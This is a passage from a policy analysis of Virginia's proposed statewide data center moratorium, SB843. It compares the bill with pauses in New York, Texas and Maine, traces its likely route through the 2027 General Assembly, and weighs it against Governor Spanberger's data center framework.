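For one year, the act would stop New York's Department of Environmental Conservation, the state's counterpart to DEQ, from issuing permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more. It would not affect other state, local or federal approvals, as Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval* explains.

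A developer at an early stage might lose little time under this rule, because the town could review the project while the state's permits were on hold, but one who needed only the environmental permit would lose the full year. SB843 would stop local review and state permitting at the same time.

The pause is also only a small part of the New York act. Utilities would have to put large data centers in their own rate class and charge them for the grid upgrades they need and for any increase in energy prices that their demand causes. Virginia's new rate rules don't solve that problem. New York's solution would be hard to carry out, since regulators would have to work out how much of each price increase data centers caused. Utilities would have until June 1, 2030 to put the new rates in place, long after the one-year pause ends.

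The Business Council of New York State called the moratorium "unnecessary and damaging to the state's economic development efforts". It wanted the state's utility regulator to deal with the costs in a case the regulator had already opened. Opponents of SB843 could make a similar argument, because the SCC is already changing how Dominion charges data centers.

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which pauses state permits for the largest data centers for up to a year while the state develops standards for siting, energy and the environment. McGuireWoods describes it as the first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities that major cloud companies use. The firm's survey mentions the order but not the bill, and it is unclear whether Hochul signed or vetoed it. If she didn't sign it, New York may have a pause without the bill's new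 rules on electricity costs.

New York's order will expire by mid-July 2027, about two weeks after SB843's pause would begin. Virginia's legislators will therefore have to decide on SB843 before they know whether New York wrote its standards within a year.

Governor Spanberger probably couldn't achieve as much by executive order as SB843 would. She could direct the Department of Environmental Quality, but the State Corporation Commission is independent of the governor, and only the General Assembly can suspend local zoning powers.

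### Texas stops grid connections

On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered a moratorium on new data center connections to the grid. He had courted data center companies and called his state the "epicenter" of AI development. McGuireWoods reports that the moratorium will last until the state's Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, complete a comprehensive audit.

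Timing probably influenced Abbott's choice. The Texas legislature was not due to meet until early 2027, and ERCOT expected to approve connection plans for a first wave of data centers, called Batch Zero, that April. According to *Push to regulate Texas data centers crimped by calendar* (Webb, 2026), these projects could request 100,000 megawatts, about 20 times what all of Virginia's data centers used in late 2024. Some experts expected them to use only 20,000 to 50,000 megawatts. To qualify, a developer had to control its land and pay $50,000 per megawatt, or $7.5 million for a 150-megawatt campus.

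It is unclear whether Abbott's order applies to Batch Zero. If it does, and the auditors finish before April 2027, the order might delay few of those projects.

The Texas order deals with the grid more directly than SB843 does. A data center adds to demand only when it connects, and Abbott's order stops the connection. SB843 might still let a utility connect a project that had completed every other step. Texas would also get more of the benefit from a pause because most of the state is on its own grid, while Virginia shares PJM's market with other states.

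The Texas order does much less for neighbors of a proposed data center than SB843 would. According to McGuireWoods, the order covers only grid connections, so a developer could apparently keep clearing land and putting up buildings. Some developers might install gas turbines to start operating sooner, as Vantage did in Loudoun.

The Data Center Coalition, which opposes a statewide moratorium in Virginia, warned Texas against changing the rules for projects already under way. Its Texas energy policy director, Cameron Poursoltan, told Webb that this would create uncertainty and harm investment. Juliana Sersen, an energy lawyer, expected Texas courts to accept retroactive laws that protect the grid, but thought other new requirements would have to exempt existing projects to avoid lawsuits. Her advice was specific to Texas, whose constitution restricts retroactive laws.

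McGuireWoods doesn't say how many projects the New York or Texas order has delayed. It does cite an estimate by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, that moratoriums and other restrictions nationwide have blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects. That figure doesn't show how many developers gave up and how many moved elsewhere.

### Exemptions and studies

| Measure | Exemptions | Study or planning | Status in early December 2026 |
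|---|---|---|---|
| SB843 | None reported | A stated aim, with no reported requirement | Filed for the 2027 session |
| HB1515 | None | None | Almost certainly dead |
| Loudoun County's pause | Unclear | Review of environmental and energy effects | Approved November 17 |
| New York's bill | Projects under construction, and renewals or changes of existing permits | Environmental report within 18 months | Passed June 4, governor's decision unclear |
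| New York's executive order | Unclear | New state standards | Signed July 14 |
| Texas's executive order | Unclear | Audit of data center connections | Issued August 3 |

New York's exemptions would protect campuses under construction and let operating data centers change their permits, which SB843 might not do. The exemptions would not help a developer who had every local approval but had not started building.

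Maine's legislature passed a statewide data center moratorium, LD 307, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026. She objected to how its exemptions affected one project, a $550 million redevelopment of an old industrial site in the town of Jay. Legislators failed to override the veto, and Mills set up an advisory council on data centers instead. Virginia's legislators are likely to hear from many developers who want an exemption.

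The New York act is much more specific than SB843 about what the state must study. Its environmental agency would have to report on electricity, water, farmland, pollution, noise and public subsidies, and recommend new laws. But the agency would have 18 months to finish and the pause would last only 12, so New York could start issuing permits again six months before the report was due.

SB843 would leave enough time for a study of that kind. If Virginia began one on July 1, 2027 and took 18 months, it would finish by January 1, 2029, and legislators would have two regular sessions to act on it before the pause ended. This timing is a good reason for a three-year pause, if legislators add a study requirement to SB843.

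## Where does the bill stand in the General Assembly, and what would it need to pass?

SB843 is a prefiled bill, meaning Perry submitted it before the session in which legislators will consider it. As of December 6, 2026, that session is more than five weeks away. No committee has held a hearing on the bill, and nobody has amended or voted on it.

Press accounts name Roem as the only co-sponsor and don't mention a committee assignment, a matching bill in the House of Delegates or a fiscal impact statement, which is the state's estimate of what a bill would cost. SB843's cost might look small at first because existing data centers would keep paying the electricity tax, which expires a year into the pause anyway.

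### What has happened since October

Most of the activity has been outside the legislature. Environmental groups had already planned a two-week series of marches for a statewide pause, and Perry released her draft three days after the first march. Appalachian Voices' *March for a Moratorium* (2026) lists stops in Alexandria, Winchester, Leesburg, Culpeper, Danville, Virginia Beach and Roanoke. The organizers' event page, Action Network's *March for a Moratorium*, gives Richmond as the last stop.

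More than 200 people marched on October 21 in Roanoke, a region where Google is considering two large facilities, according to WFIR's *Hundreds rally in Grandin Village demanding statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Nwoko (2026) reported in *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers* that hundreds more rallied in Richmond on October 24 over energy costs and the environment. These are modest crowds for a state of nearly nine million people. Where the rallies took place matters more than their turnout, because Perry and Roem both represent Northern Virginia and will need votes from places like Danville and Roanoke.

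Some of the groups that met in Hanover County on November 11 had stood beside Governor Spanberger in September when she presented her own data center plan. Heckt reported that several leading groups now criticize that plan because it allows approvals to continue while legislators debate it.

Legislators have filed several other moratorium bills. Neither House Speaker Don Scott nor Senator Louise Lucas, who led the two sides of the 2026 budget fight, appears to have taken a public position on SB843.

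### The path through the session

The session opens on January 13, 2027. The Virginia Constitution limits sessions in odd-numbered years to 30 days, but legislators usually extend them to 46 days, which requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The later dates in this table are estimates based on the 2025 schedule.

| Stage | Likely date | What SB843 would need |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee | From January 13 | A majority of the members voting |
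| Senate floor | By about February 9 | A majority of those voting, with at least 16 in favor |
| House committee | February | A majority of the members voting |
| House floor | By about February 27 | A majority of those voting, with at least 40 in favor |
| Governor | By about March 29 | A signature, or no action |
| Reconvened session | About April 7 | A majority to accept the governor's amendments, or two-thirds to override a veto |

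The Senate Committee on Local Government is the most likely to receive SB843 first. It received Roem's SB94, according to the Virginia General Assembly's text of that bill, which concerned the same kinds of local approval that SB843 would suspend. But SB843 would also restrict the SCC and power projects, so the Senate clerk could send it to Commerce and Labor, which usually handles electricity bills.

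SB94 had to get through two committees. Local Government approved it 8 to 5, with one abstention, and sent it to Finance and Appropriations. That committee rewrote the bill and approved it 10 to 5, according to VA AWWA's *SB 94 (Roem)*, a bill tracker from the Virginia section of a water industry association. SB843 could take the same route because it would affect tax revenue. Lucas, who chairs the finance committee, has been one of the data center industry's harshest critics, but her fight with it in 2026 was over taxes.

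A bill that clears committee normally comes up on the Senate floor on three separate days, with the decisive vote on the third. SB843 would have about four weeks to pass the Senate before crossover, the deadline for each chamber to finish its own bills and start on those from the other chamber.

House Speaker Scott decides which committee receives a Senate bill. SB94 went to Counties, Cities and Towns, which deals with local government. HB1515, the 2026 moratorium bill, went to the Rules Committee, according to the Virginia General Assembly's text. If Scott sent SB843 to Rules, it would go before the committee that put off HB1515, a milder moratorium, a year earlier.

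House committees usually send a bill to a small subcommittee first, and many bills get no further. If the House passed SB843 with changes, the Senate would have to accept them or negotiate. SB94 went through this process in 2026. Negotiators from both chambers were still working on it in the session's final week, according to Cardinal News' *Bills on data center siting and water usage remain unresolved* (2026).

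Governor Spanberger could sign SB843, let it become law without her signature, veto it or propose amendments. She would have seven days to act on the bill if it reached her early in the session, or 30 days after adjournment if it passed near the end. Legislators then return for a short reconvened session to consider her vetoes and amendments.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, or 27 senators and 67 delegates if everyone attends. A governor can be in a stronger position by proposing amendments than by vetoing a bill immediately, because if legislators reject the amendments, the bill returns to the governor, who can then veto it when it is too late for them to override. Youngkin vetoed the site assessment bill this way in 2025.

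### Could the Democrats pass it alone?

Democrats control both chambers, having won 21 of the Senate's 40 seats in 2023 and 64 of the House's 100 seats in 2025. If every senator voted and all the Republicans opposed SB843, Perry could lose one Democrat, because Lieutenant Governor Ghazala Hashmi, also a Democrat, could break the tie. If she lost two, she would need a Republican vote. In the House, the bill could pass without any Republican votes even if 13 Democrats opposed it.

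But Democrats are divided on data centers. In April 2026 they returned to Richmond for a special session on the budget and left within hours without a deal. Whiteford's *Virginia Data Center Tax Reform* (2026) described "significant rifts among the Democratic majorities". A moratorium could divide them further because it would set environmental groups against construction unions, and Democrats often rely on both.

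No Republican legislator in Virginia appears to have endorsed SB843, but some Republicans might support a pause. Two joined Perry's 2025 package, and the governor who ordered the Texas pause is a Republican.

SB94 gives some idea of how a restrictive bill does in the Senate. The Senate first passed it by 21 votes to 18, with one abstention, when it still confined data centers to industrial land. After negotiators removed that limit, the Senate approved the final version 29 to 10. SB843 would go further than the industrial limit by stopping new approvals everywhere, including on industrial land. Senators may have become more willing to restrict the industry since then, but Perry would be starting from a very narrow majority.

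An earlier start, which many environmental groups want, would be far harder to pass. Virginia laws normally take effect on July 1, and an emergency law that takes effect sooner needs support from four-fifths of the members voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that is 32 senators and 80 delegates.

### How Virginia bills usually fail

Few bills lose a final vote on the floor. Most of those that fail do so in committee, in one of several ways:

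- **Passed by indefinitely.** A Senate committee votes to drop the bill. The committee can change its mind later in the session but rarely does.
- **Laid on the table.** This is the usual House equivalent, and a subcommittee can do it.
- **Left in committee.** The committee never votes on the bill before its deadline.
- **Stricken.** The committee removes the bill, usually because its sponsor has asked to withdraw it.
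- **Incorporated.** The committee folds the bill into a similar one. The first bill goes no further under its own number, but its ideas may survive.

SB94, for example, absorbed a bill from Senator Adam Ebbin. A committee could also combine the moratorium bills filed for 2027, so if SB843 were listed as incorporated into another bill, that wouldn't necessarily mean the Senate had rejected a pause. But the surviving bill might set a pause of a different length or include different exemptions.

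In 2026 legislators could also continue a bill to the next year. MultiState (2026) counts 46 of the 61 data center bills as carried over, which is every bill that didn't go to the governor. That seems too high, since HB155 and several others failed outright. According to Seltzer, about half of the bills had been continued or left in committee.

The House Rules Committee continued HB1515 by voice vote, according to BillTrack50, so there is no record of how its members voted individually.

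Legislators can't carry SB843 over to 2028, because Virginia allows bills to carry over only from an even-numbered year to an odd-numbered one. They will have to pass it in 2027 or let it die. A committee could let it die without a vote, which would spare most legislators from taking a public position.

### What does Spanberger want instead?

Spanberger rejected data center bans in July 2026, shortly after she signed the budget with the new electricity tax. She called them "walking away from the table" (Rowe, 2026, *Spanberger distances herself from data center ban proposals*).

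On September 18 she signed Executive Order 22 and announced a plan called the Data Center Accountability Framework. The order also covers risks from artificial intelligence. It directs the state's chief transformation officer to coordinate the work and to lead a task force jointly with the governor's counsel and the secretary of administration.

The framework has five "pillars", which lowkell (2026) quotes in full in *VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Lays Out "New Nation-Leading Standards and Initiatives"*, a post on a Democratic blog. Most are broad goals, but press accounts describe some specific proposals that fit under them.

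| Pillar | Goal | Specific proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Community engagement | Give residents timely information and a real role in decisions | Ban nondisclosure agreements between localities and developers; end automatic local approval above 25 megawatts |
| Environment | Set high standards for air, water, land and noise | Cleaner backup generators; faster noise rules; stronger water protections |
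| Affordability | Make data centers pay their fair share of the power system | Charge the industry more for infrastructure that only data centers need |
| Clean energy and the grid | Have data centers support new clean power and adjust their demand | None reported |
| Workforce | Create lasting jobs, training and local business | None reported |

Some of these proposals need new laws. Nondisclosure agreements can prevent local officials from telling residents about a project, so banning them would help neighbors organize before a vote. Ending automatic approval would put projects to a vote. The Hanover data center beside the November rally went ahead without one. At the rally, Blair St. Leger Olson of the League of Conservation Voters complained that the industry "breaks ground before we're able to fight back". These two proposals address that complaint more directly than anything else in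 the plan.

DEQ is studying how quietly data centers can operate so that it can set a statewide noise standard. It is also studying which areas east of Interstate 95 have too little water for unrestricted evaporative cooling, which can use hundreds of millions of gallons a year. Heckt expected that study in November. The generator proposal may add less, because a 2026 law already requires new data center generators to meet a stricter emissions standard.

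The goal that data center growth "should lower—not raise—energy costs" for households and other customers is very ambitious. JLARC projected that growth would raise their costs even with a fair division of costs, so cost rules alone probably can't meet this goal. Power supply would have to grow faster than JLARC expected, or demand more slowly, and no specific proposal in the framework limits demand.

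### Would the governor veto SB843?

Spanberger doesn't appear to have commented on SB843 or threatened to veto it. Her remark about bans came three months before Perry released the bill, and she could treat a pause with a fixed end date differently from a permanent ban. But environmental groups had been asking her for a pause for weeks before she announced the framework, and she didn't include one. Williamsburg Yorktown Daily reported that the plan didn't include even a temporary moratorium while officials worked out its details.

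If the governor vetoes SB843, the veto would almost certainly stand. Even if every Democrat voted to override their own governor, they would need votes from six Republican senators and three Republican delegates.

The framework also gives Democrats an alternative to the pause. They could vote for its stricter rules, tell voters they had acted, and let SB843 die in committee. Both could also pass, since nothing in the framework conflicts with a pause.

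Critics of the framework want approvals to stop while legislators write the new rules, but SB843 would begin on July 1, 2027, the same day that most laws from the session take effect. The bill's opponents could ask why Virginia should stop approving data centers just as its new protections start. Perry's best answer would be that the framework improves individual projects but, so far, doesn't establish how many the grid can support.

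### What favors passage, and what doesn't?

Support for a pause is wider than it was a year ago. Jay Ford, the Chesapeake Bay Foundation's Virginia policy manager, told Heckt that his group's new support for a moratorium showed "how this issue has moved" and that he hoped the governor was taking note. Loudoun's decision to pause approvals also makes it harder to dismiss the idea as hostile to the industry, because no county has gained more tax revenue from data centers.

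The legislature's record is less encouraging for Perry. The House put off HB1515, a halt that would have lasted at most two years and not affected state permits. Perry's SB339 on costs and HB155 on state review of large projects also stalled, even though neither would have halted approvals. Legislators who did not pass these smaller measures would have to change their minds considerably to pass SB843.

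No published poll appears to have asked Virginians about SB843. In a Christopher Newport University poll, 63 percent of Virginians wanted laws requiring new data centers to use renewable or nuclear energy, according to Cardinal News' *New governor could see new versions of old bills* (2026). That shows strong support for regulation, but the question assumed that construction would continue. Despite that support, budget negotiators in 2026 dropped the House's plan to attach clean energy conditions to the industry's tax break.

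All 140 legislative seats are on the ballot on November 2, 2027, four months after the pause would begin. The election could help the bill in districts where residents are fighting a data center or a power line, and hurt it where construction unions are strong or a county is relying on the tax revenue. The Senate majority is so small that a few members from competitive districts could decide the result.

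If SB843 fails, supporters would have to file a new bill, with a new start date, for the session that opens in January 2028, when the newly elected legislature takes office. Localities could keep approving projects in the meantime.
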